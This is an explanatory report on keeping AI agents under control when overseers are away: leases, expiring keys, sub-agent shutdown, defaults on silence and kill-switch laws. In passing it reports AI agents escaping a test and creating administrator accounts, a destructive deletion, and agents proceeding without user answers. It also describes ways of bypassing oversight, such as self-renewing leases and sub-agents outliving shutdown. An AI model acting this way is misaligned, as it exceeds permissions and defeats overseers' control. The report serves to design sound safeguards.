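On the morning of 31 January 2003, a train with 47 passengers and two crew left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. It accelerated downhill for almost two kilometres, entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and overturned. The driver and six passengers died. The official investigation report, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, says it is highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly because of his heart. Railway Gazette reports that Peter McInerney, who led a separate Special Commission of Inquiry, concluded that the driver had fallen unconscious after a cardiac arrest.

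The train had a dead-man system. The driver had to hold a foot pedal in a middle position or keep a handle twisted, and if he did neither, the emergency brakes came on. But he weighed about 118 kg, and the weight of his legs probably held the pedal in place after he collapsed. In a simulator, volunteers of his size held the pedal in place with the weight of their legs without trying. The pedals that investigators measured took 84 to 96 newtons of force to set, but did not release until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

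The railway had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988 a training instructor wrote to the manager in charge of the new trains that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal down. In 1991 the manufacturer conceded that this was theoretically possible for someone heavier than 115 kg. The NSW Ministry of Transport found no evidence that anyone then made the system safer. The only documented check at the 90-day inspection was for an engineer to press the pedal until a light came on. This tested whether a driver could hold the brakes off, but not whether the brakes would come on if the driver lost consciousness.

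The guard, at the other end of the train, was the second defence. He had an emergency brake, but he told investigators that he didn't realise the train was out of control until it failed to slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. Some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, which may have contributed. But the train had already been running fast for 15 minutes, other drivers often exceeded the limit on that stretch, and the guard was probably very tired. Nobody had trained him to recognise a speeding train. He was like an overseer who has a stop button but no clear sign that she should press it.

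Some other trains on the network had a vigilance control, which requires the driver to do something at intervals. If he doesn't, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm and finally applies the brakes. This train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the type of vigilance control fitted to the railway's modified double-deck intercity trains would have slowed it enough to keep it upright. The ministry's investigators warned that on other stretches of track a train could overturn before even the fastest of these devices acted, so they did not consider them a reliable replacement for the pedal.

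The Special Commission recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against a driver's incapacity. The state government at first supported this only in principle, pending a review of trains with more than one person in the cab. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), a report by ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator, lists the recommendation as implemented.

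### Renewal that takes attention

Some Sydney drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging the stick of a signalling flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled at random. The ministry does not blame a flag for the accident, but the marks suggest that people will bypass a safety device that is tiring to use.

The software version of the flag is a script that renews the lease automatically. An engineer might write one as a temporary fix after missed confirmations have stopped the night's work three times. The lease then shows only that the script is running. Letting the agent renew its own lease also removes the protection, because a faulty agent may renew it as reliably as a healthy one. The service that issues keys should accept confirmations only from a person's own login, and the agents' accounts should have no access to it.

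A person can also renew without paying attention, because tapping "continue" every half hour soon becomes a habit that people can do half asleep. Modern vigilance controls on trains also count the work of driving as a response. An AI system's operator can similarly renew the lease when the overseer completes a real oversight task, such as deciding on a questioned refund or finding a planted alert. This reduces the number of separate confirmations and makes each renewal better evidence that the overseer is paying attention.

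On a quiet night there may be no such work. The system could then show a question that the supervisor can answer only by looking at the screen, such as which of three totals matches the refunds paid in the last half hour. It should shuffle the answers and preselect none. Each renewal should reset the clock to 30 minutes rather than add 30 more, or he could tap the button 16 times at the start of his shift and leave.

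A correct answer shows only that the overseer looked. He could still misjudge what he saw, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. A lease protects against an overseer's absence, but protecting against his mistakes requires a second defence that doesn't depend on him, such as an automatic cap on refunds.

The check that the railway did not document is easy to do with a lease. Once a month, the supervisor should withhold his confirmation and see whether the agents lose their keys on time.

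### Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and copied keys

An agent's lease achieves little if the programs it started can outlive it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes this failure. Someone shuts down a supervising agent, but the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen.

One proposal includes three controls. Under recursive shutdown, an agent that receives a stop signal passes it to every sub-agent it has started. A time limit makes each sub-agent shut itself down if it is orphaned. Caps on the number of sub-agents, their calls to other services and their use of computing power limit what any sub-agents still running can do.

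Recursive shutdown is a form of revocation, so it depends on a message getting through, and a supervising agent that has crashed may not pass it on. A limited lifespan needs no message, but the operator has to set it correctly. If every agent gets a fresh 60-minute lifespan when it starts, an agent in its 59th minute can launch a sub-agent, which can launch another in its own 59th minute. The last one can run until almost three hours after a person last confirmed anything, and the chain can continue indefinitely if each new agent launches another before it expires.

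Each sub-agent should therefore inherit the time its parent has left, less a small allowance for delay, so that its permission ends no later than any permission above it in the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a system that would enforce such a rule. An agent may do only what every link in its chain of delegation may do, and only with permissions that have not passed their individual time limits. In tests of the core program, the rule that authority can only shrink as it passes down held in every trial, and a decision took less than ten millionths of a second. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, has not yet tested the full design on a benchmark with live agents.

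A sub-agent is unlikely to check whether the person at the top of the chain is still there. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a long chain may act as an "unthinking router", passing on any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety filter. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a fresh check of authority at every privileged action, especially after a handover, a delay or a retry.

Scheduled jobs can more easily run after permission expires, because no agent has to be running when they start. If the refund agent schedules a job to retry failed payments at 4 a.m., the scheduler will run it even if the agent's lease lapsed at 2 a.m. Rather than store its own key, the job should request one from the same service when it starts. The service will refuse if nobody has confirmed recently. Jobs created by agents should also have an end date, so that renewing a lease in the morning doesn't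 restart forgotten jobs.

When a short-lived key expires, every copy an agent has made stops working too, which is the key's main advantage over a password. But many databases check a key only when a program connects, so a connection opened at 1:59 can stay open long after the key expires at 2:00. The database has to close such connections itself. Expiry also doesn't stop an agent from using permanent keys it finds, such as the token at PocketOS, or accounts it creates, such as the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents set up in July.

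An operator that passes work to another company's agents cannot shut those agents down itself. Reid and colleagues base their framework on this loss of control, dividing deployments by how much governance the agents share. Expiring access is especially useful here because the operator can stop renewing the other firm's access to its systems without asking for help. The other firm's agents may keep running, but once their access expires, they can no longer access the operator's data or money.

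### What the standards and the Model Spec require

Many agents get access to outside services through OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the service state when each access key expires. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and uses OAuth for authorisation, says access keys should be short-lived but sets no maximum lifetime.

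Neither rule ties expiry to a person's presence. OAuth also provides refresh tokens, longer-lived keys that a program exchanges for new access keys while the user is away. This is convenient for a calendar app, but it can have the same effect as the renewal script when an agent uses it. In security guidance published in 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force says refresh tokens should expire after a period without use. An agent that works all night keeps using its token, so this rule would not stop it, however long its overseer had been gone.

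The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is stricter. It requires every grant of autonomy to include a "shutdown timer", meaning a time or condition at which the model must stop until someone confirms a new grant. A model that directs other agents should pass the same limits on to them. This is close to a lease with inherited expiry, but it sets no maximum length. It also relies on the model to stop itself, and the model might lose track of the time or ignore it, so an operator still needs keys that expire.

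### When the person who gave the authority dies or falls ill

Long before computers, lawyers faced the same choice between permission that lasts until someone revokes it and permission that lapses on its own. In the law of agency, a principal authorises another person, called an agent, to act for them. This section uses "representative" instead of "agent" to avoid confusion with AI systems.

Under the traditional common-law rule, a representative's authority ended as soon as the principal died or lost mental capacity, even if the representative didn't know. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), English solicitors defended a lawsuit without knowing that their client had been certified as being of unsound mind. The Court of Appeal ordered them to pay the other side's costs because they had claimed authority they no longer had.

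The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law published in 2006, gives representatives more protection. The principal's death ends a representative's authority only when the representative has notice of it. Incapacity ends that authority only when the representative has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has declared it, so one night's unconsciousness would not normally be enough. This is fairer, but it has the same weakness as revocation, because authority continues until a message arrives. A lease avoids both problems, since everyone knows the end time in advance and nobody has to diagnose the principal.

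Sometimes people want the authority they grant to continue after they can no longer make decisions themselves. An ordinary power of attorney, a document that lets someone manage another person's affairs, traditionally stopped working when its maker developed dementia and most needed the help. In 1954 Virginia passed a law allowing a durable power of attorney, which continues through incapacity but still ends at death. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model law that many US states have adopted, a power is durable unless the document says otherwise, and it doesn't lapse over time unless the document includes an end date.

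An API key with no expiry date works like a durable power of attorney that nobody chose to grant. It stays valid if the engineer who issued it falls ill, and even if she dies. But a person who holds a durable power of attorney owes duties of loyalty and care, and a court can review what they do. An AI agent with a permanent key has no such duties, and the overseer who would have reviewed its work may be the person who is missing.

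Permission for an AI agent to run without renewal should therefore be a written exception. The hospital has good reason to make one for its drug-scheduling agent, since patients need their medicines whether or not the duty engineer answers. It should list the few things the agent may keep doing without confirmation, such as following doses that doctors have already approved, and name someone outside the engineer's team to review them each morning. There is no comparable reason to exempt the refund agent, so its permission should end when nobody renews it.

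## Choosing what happens when nobody answers

At 3.15 a.m., the mail-order company's paging system has called two engineers, the warehouse supervisor and the head of operations about a severe alert, and none of them has answered. The supervisor renewed the agents' lease just before the alert, so the agents can run for almost another 15 minutes. The paging system has no one left to call, so it now applies the default on silence, which the company had to choose in advance.

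A default is also needed when nothing is wrong, such as when an agent asks a question at 11 p.m. and the only person who can answer has gone to bed. Because the question concerns one action, the software can refuse that action and let other work continue. The default for an unanswered alert has to cover everything the agent does, because the agent may already be doing damage.

### Six possible defaults

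| Default | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The work is finished by morning | Silence counts as consent |
| Keep waiting | The decision stays with a person | One early question can cost a whole night's work |
| Refuse the action | The agent can get on with other tasks | It may try another route to the same result |
| Pause everything | This limits the damage from a fault nobody has diagnosed yet | Healthy work stops too, perhaps halfway through |
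| Move to a safe state | This suits systems that are dangerous to halt abruptly | Someone has to design and test the safe state first |
| Let another machine decide | It answers in seconds at any hour | It can be wrong, and may share the agent's blind spots |

One agent usually needs several defaults for when nobody answers. If it asks whether a draft should begin "Dear" or "Hello", it can safely choose for itself. If it asks whether to pay a $900 refund, the software should refuse the payment until someone answers.

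Having a second model review an agent's actions reduces the number of questions the agent asks its user, but the agent still needs a default for when the user doesn't answer. OpenAI uses such a model to review the actions of Codex, its coding agent, and has published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent needs no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

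### Coding agents that carried on

Claude Code has a tool for asking the user to choose between options in the middle of a task. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic released a version in which the tool waited only 60 seconds for an answer, then returned a message that the user might be away and the model should proceed using its "best judgment". According to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, a countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds. If a user had answered part of a question and stepped away, the tool submitted the incomplete answer and the model guessed the rest.

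The timer did not apply to permission prompts or plan approvals. This did not help users who had turned off permission prompts, because their agent stopped only to ask questions. Anthropic had not listed the change in its release notes, and users could disable the timer only through an undocumented setting they learned about from one another.

Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, apologised and explained that questions had unexpectedly been blocking long jobs. Some users sympathised. One had left Claude working on a project for hours and returned to find it had asked a question near the start. Thariq said he had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, but that some users had come to treat it as one. This is likely to happen with any pause that users can rely on, so a developer who shortens one should assume that somebody was using it as a safeguard.

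Anthropic reversed the default about two days after the first complaint on its issue tracker. Questions now wait indefinitely unless the user chooses a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) warns that when the limit runs out, the tool takes whichever option the user had highlighted, which may not be the one marked as recommended.

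Anthropic has since added more ways to choose refusal. Its changelog for Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026) lists a setting, introduced on 6 November, that denies an action instead of waiting for permission and lets the agent continue its turn. Three days earlier, the company had given developers an option to block an action when their own checking program fails. Without that option, a crashed checker could let through an action it had not approved.

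In Cursor, another coding tool, a fault caused agents to continue without an answer. In February 2026 a user reported in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* that the agent had asked questions in a mode meant only for planning. When the questions timed out, the agent implemented the plan and tried to push changes to a database. Cursor's staff called this a known issue and advised the user to answer before the timeout.

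Another user left eight test questions unanswered and described the results on Cursor's forum in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. The agent's wait ended after anything from 18 minutes to more than three hours, and on an earlier night it had ended after 44 seconds. Each time, the software reported that the user had skipped the question, once while the user was typing an answer. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault. When an idle connection dropped, the software closed the question with an empty reply, which the agent could not distinguish from a deliberate skip.

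The fix took several attempts. In June, staff replied to *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that recent versions no longer skipped questions, but the user tried the latest version three times and the agent went ahead without an answer each time. Staff later said that from version 3.10 a question stays open even if the connection drops.

Nobody at Cursor seems to have decided that silence should mean consent. An operator can find this kind of fault by leaving a harmless question unanswered overnight and then checking what the agent did. The software should also send the agent different messages for "the user has no preference" and "nobody replied".

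*Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) explains that a question from OpenAI's Codex can also have a time limit, after which the program running Codex may settle it without the user. At the end of July, users were still asking OpenAI for a simple way to turn this off. Mercer, a pen name used by the software company Aident, suggests letting an unattended agent make its own choices in read-only research and having it stop before it writes, buys or deletes anything.

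Agents tend to carry on, perhaps partly because of how developers measure them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that common benchmarks reward an agent for finishing a task even when it guessed a missing detail. They cite a finding that graders of web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card number. They propose a program outside the model that blocks the next action when information, confirmation or authority is missing. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and left 75 to 92 per cent of authorised scenarios usable. Obstructing up to a quarter of legitimate work would annoy people during the day, but it is easier to accept at night, when the work can wait a few hours for someone to clear it.

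### When a stop is worth its cost

If nobody answers an alert, the software can apply the rule given earlier for when the warehouse supervisor should act. It should stop the agent if *p*, the probability that the alert is real, is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the cost of a needless stop and *H* is the harm that a stop would prevent.

If a needless stop costs $20,000 and a real fault would do $2 million of harm, the threshold for stopping is about 1 per cent. Even the poor monitor described earlier is above that threshold, because 1.8 per cent of its alerts were real. If the system stopped after each of 100 unanswered alerts from that monitor, the needless stops would cost about $2 million and the necessary ones would prevent about $3.6 million of harm. But about 98 of the 100 stops would be needless, and staff might well disable the mechanism before it prevented any harm.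 Reducing false alarms therefore matters even when alerts meet the threshold.

*H* includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so it depends on when somebody will next check on the agents. False refunds cost the mail-order company about $42 a minute. At 3.15 a.m., with nobody due to wake until seven, a stop would save about $9,450. If a needless stop costs $400, the threshold for stopping is about 4 per cent. At 6.45 a.m. a stop would save only $630, and the threshold rises to 39 per cent. The company could reasonably have its software stop the agents on weak evidence in the middle of the night but wait for a person just before the morning shift.

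An unanswered page can be evidence of a real fault, because an agent that has gone wrong may also have muted alerts or overloaded the paging service. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of alerts are real, and that 20 per cent of pages about real faults go unanswered, compared with 2 per cent of pages about false alarms. When nobody answers, the probability that the alert is real rises from 2 to 17 per cent. The size of the increase depends on the figures, but the probability rises whenever the same fault can both cause damage and block the page.

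### Where the calculation misleads

Operators rarely know *H*, and the harm from a typical fault can be a poor estimate of it. Suppose that 99 out of 100 real faults would do $50,000 of harm and the other one would do $200 million. The average is just over $2 million, which gives the threshold of 1 per cent. An operator who used $50,000 instead would get a threshold of 29 per cent and let almost every alert pass.

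Nobody can precisely estimate how often such a rare disaster happens either. If it made up one in 1,000 real faults, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and if it made up three in 100, about 0.3 per cent, so the formula can't settle what to do about an alert that is 2 per cent likely to be real. It may be easier to reduce *C*, for example by having the agent save its work every few minutes so that a stop loses little. Averages also understate the danger to a company that a $200 million loss would bankrupt, because it would not survive to benefit from the stops it avoided.

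Several alerts at once can give false confidence. When the poor monitor flags a session, the probability that the session is harmful is 1.8 per cent. If a second monitor of the same quality, working independently, also flags it, the probability rises to about 76 per cent. But if both monitors read the same log and apply similar rules, the probability stays near 1.8 per cent. Before an operator lets two alerts trigger a larger stop, it should check how often the monitors make the same mistakes.

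The formula also treats each stop as separate. Stopping one of 12 complaint agents does very little harm because the other 11 can take over its work, but stopping all 12 does more than 12 times as much harm because nobody is left to answer customers.

When lives depend on a system, *C* and *H* may both include deaths, which dollar figures obscure. The hospital's drug-scheduling agent needs a third option besides stopping and carrying on, such as printing the doses that doctors have already approved and accepting no new ones. Someone has to build that option before the alert, because the software can only choose from the options it already has.

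### Cars that ask their drivers to take over

Carmakers have had to design a safe state for a car to enter when its driver doesn't respond, because a car that switched itself off at speed would be dangerous. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the terms for approving cars that keep their own lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When such a car reaches a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over.

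The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It must escalate its request within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights, brakes gently and stops at the safest place it can reach. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless something has failed badly. At 130 km/h, a car that waited ten seconds and then braked at the normal limit of 4 metres per second squared would travel about 520 metres before it stopped. When the need for a driver is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the system must make the request early enough for the car to stop before getting there.

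The car also checks whether the driver could respond before a takeover is needed. It looks for at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or a touch on the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, and within another 15 seconds it prompts the driver to take over. An AI operator could copy this by having the paging system send a silent test to the responder's phone at the start of each shift and every hour after that. If the phone is off, the system can call her deputy before there is an emergency.

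Restarting is harder than stopping, and the same should be true for an AI agent. After the manoeuvre, the car must not move off without manual input, and the driver can't switch the automated system back on until the engine has been restarted.

The refund agent could have a minimum-risk manoeuvre too. The agent would finish the payment in progress, start no others, put a notice on the complaints page and save a list of unfinished cases. After 60 seconds, the control program would end the agent's process even if these steps were incomplete, since a faulty agent might never finish them.

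Stopping does not always remove the danger. If a car can't reach the hard shoulder, the regulation lets it stop in its own lane, where other traffic might hit it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026. A late drafting proposal for this new regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. The newer term makes a weaker claim and is probably more accurate.

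### When every car asks at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

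Waymo has not published the length of the queue, but a small example shows how fast one can grow. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait half an hour. Doubling the staff to 20 people would still leave the queue growing by 20 a minute.

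The cars kept waiting by default, which is harmless in a parking space but blocks traffic at a junction. Some also blocked one another. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School that studies technology, freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if the people helping treat each car as a separate case.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars, and said they had worked during smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". This seems reasonable, given how many dark traffic lights the cars had already crossed. But a person now checks fewer crossings, so a mistake in how the cars judge a dark junction would be more likely to go uncaught.

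Agents can produce the same surge. If a payment provider goes down at midnight, 500 agents may all ask within a minute whether to retry. As with repeated alerts, the operator should combine those requests into one question about the provider. If nobody answers, the agents should release any records they have locked before they stop, so that they don't block other work. They should restart in batches, because 500 simultaneous retries could bring the provider down again.

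### Shutting a system down without asking anyone

On 2 September 2026 OpenAI told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that it was developing automated shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The company wants software to end tests when nobody answers a page, and eventually to handle severe problems without a person. For now, responders decide under the 30-minute rule. OpenAI did not give the lawmakers the logs they had requested from the July break-in, which makes it harder for them to judge whether automated shutdown would have worked.

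Tests are a sensible place to begin, since OpenAI can repeat one that it stopped needlessly. A 15-minute timer started by the 12:03 alert on 19 July would have ended the run at 12:18, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But a timer that is cancelled when someone acknowledges the page might not have ended the run that day, because responders could have been investigating the whole time. It also would not have ended the run on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff responded and let the run continue.

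When damage happens as fast as the deletion at PocketOS, software has to stop the AI system without waiting for anyone. Automatic action is easier to accept here than it was in Perimeter, the Soviet launch system, because a mistaken stop can usually be reversed.

Besides stopping a system needlessly, an automatic rule can provoke the behaviour that triggers it. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes whenever the main share index moved by 5 per cent and for the rest of the day at 7 per cent. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt locked them in, and the regulator suspended the rule that week. An agent rewarded for finishing its task might likewise hurry or skip checks if it knew a shutdown was near. An operator can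 partly avoid this by hiding the countdown from the agent.

An attacker can also trigger an automatic stop on purpose. If 50 strange complaints are enough to halt the mail-order company's agents, a competitor can send 50 on the busiest night of the year. The same weakness exists wherever software refuses actions that it can't check. In November 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's auto mode for some users, so that when Anthropic's server can't check an action, the tool asks the user or denies the action. This is safer, but anyone who can cut the connection to the server can stop the work.

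Narrow stops reduce what an attacker gains. The software could first stop only the agent that raised the alert, and stop the whole group only if a second monitor, using different data, agrees. It could also fall back on fixed rules, such as paying refunds under $20 and holding the rest, so the business keeps running at a reduced level. The operator shouldn't turn off automatic stops after a few false ones in a night, because an attacker could trigger those false stops first and then do the real damage.

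A person has to answer for the machine's decision to the customers who lost a night's service, because the machine can't. The fairest choice is whoever approved the default, since the responder was asleep and the engineer who wrote the code may have had no say in the threshold. The mail-order company could record its defaults like this.

| What gets no answer | How long the software waits | What it then does | Who answers for it |
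|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the wording of a reply | 10 minutes | Uses the standard wording and marks the reply for review | Customer service manager |
| A request to pay a refund over $500 | 10 minutes | Leaves the refund unpaid until morning and lets the agent take the next complaint | Finance manager |
| A severe alert about the complaint or stock agents | 15 minutes | Stops all 17 | Head of operations |
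| A severe alert about the fraud agents | 15 minutes | Moves them to fixed rules | Payments duty manager |
| Refunds above the hourly limit | No wait | Revokes the payment keys, then pages the engineer | Finance manager |

The people in the last column are also responsible for what happens when the software lets an agent proceed. This responsibility is easy to forget because a decision to proceed may leave no trace, whereas a needless stop brings complaints the next morning. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a record of every pause that covers what was missing, what the system did about it and how it turned out. The company should keep the same record each time an agent proceeds without an answer, and the manager responsible should read those entries the next day, while there is still time to recall a refund or correct a letter.

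## What the law requires and when a government can order a stop

The mail-order company drew up its succession list, leases and defaults voluntarily, because in most industries no law requires an operator to have them. Algorithmic trading firms are an exception. Their software can lose large sums or disturb a market within minutes, and European regulators have set out in some detail how the firms must be able to stop it.

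### What trading firms must be able to do

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 12 requires a trading firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

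ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows a firm with several trading systems to use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of one button, as long as a single decision can withdraw every order at once. An operator whose agents run on four platforms could apply the same test by counting the separate decisions needed to stop them all.

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm and risk staff who do not report to that trader must both monitor the algorithm in real time whenever the firm is sending orders. Alerts must appear within five seconds. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

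Article 14 requires a continuity plan that covers the unavailability of staff and is tested every year. Under Article 15, a trading system must disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on.

No AI law yet comes as close as this regulation to dealing with an absent overseer, but the regulation sets no deadline for a person to respond to an alert and does not require a named deputy. Article 18 also requires firms to restrict the number of people with critical access to their systems, which seems to conflict with letting many people stop them. A login that can only halt trading would reduce the conflict.

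### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in a failure of the kind these rules address. In late July its staff set out to install new software on eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old, unused function, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function no longer registered when it had completed a customer's order, so once switched on it would keep trading indefinitely.

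From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails about the error to a group of staff. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they arrived. Once trading began, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. The system made some four million trades in about 45 minutes.

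The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through such an incident. Staff were at their desks, but the firm had not told them to stop first and investigate later. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, an alert after five seconds and a stop two minutes later would have limited the loss to about $21 million. A cap on repeated executions might have prevented most of that remaining loss.

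Rules alone would not have saved Knight, though. The United States already required brokers to control the risks of their market access, and in 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the operator has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

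The better reading of both articles is that one overseer, however well trained, is not enough for a system that runs day and night, because the system is still in use at 3 a.m. and a sleeping person cannot effectively oversee it. But a company with only one overseer could claim to comply, because neither article mentions a rota, a deputy or a response time, and Article 26 expressly leaves the operator free to organise its own staff. No court has ruled on the question, and an operator would have to infer a duty to arrange cover from a few general words.

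The act is clearer about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If one of the two is unavailable, the operator has to wait, so a missing response in effect counts as a refusal.

Most business agents fall outside these rules. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure, but not ordinary refunds. The act explicitly excludes fraud detection from the credit-scoring category. The hospital's drug-scheduling agent would probably count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

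Even for high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider may offer commitments. A provider that refuses a measure risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public doesn't know whether the Commission has used this power because, according to The Next Web, its AI Office publishes nothing on the subject.

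Article 93 could not replace someone on call, because its procedure suits disputes that last for weeks. It also concerns models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer runs only in its own laboratory. The Next Web describes the same uncertainty about the act's duty to report serious incidents, because OpenAI had never placed the model behind the July break-in on the market.

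### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models. The main requirements in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer decides how to respond and who may order the response, so a framework can comply without naming anyone who has the authority to halt a model at night. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

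The reporting deadlines don't make up for this. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred. Both states' deadlines run through weekends, so a developer that confirms an incident at six on a Friday evening has until six on Monday evening to report it in New York. But if nobody looks at the alert until Monday, the period starts only then, so an overseer's absence postpones the deadline.

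A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took 54 days to find and document the Medicare breach. Both laws are useful for learning from failures. Neither requires developers to have adequate staff at night, though the prospect of a public report may encourage them to.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further. It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. It would also let the government order them to do so.

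The secretary of homeland security would issue the order through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
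- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these has no minimum level of harm, so a night of unwanted refunds might arguably qualify if a large enough model ran the mail-order company's agent. But the order would have to be proportionate, and in that case it should go no further than suspending one account. The test does, however, require that an incident has already happened. Evidence that one is about to happen would not be enough.

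None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because companies would run fewer demanding tests if a bad result could shut down their business. But the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began during a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. However, the bill gives no such definition of "other structured testing".

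The model was also unreleased, and the bill covers only companies that offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out both limits. The bill therefore might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

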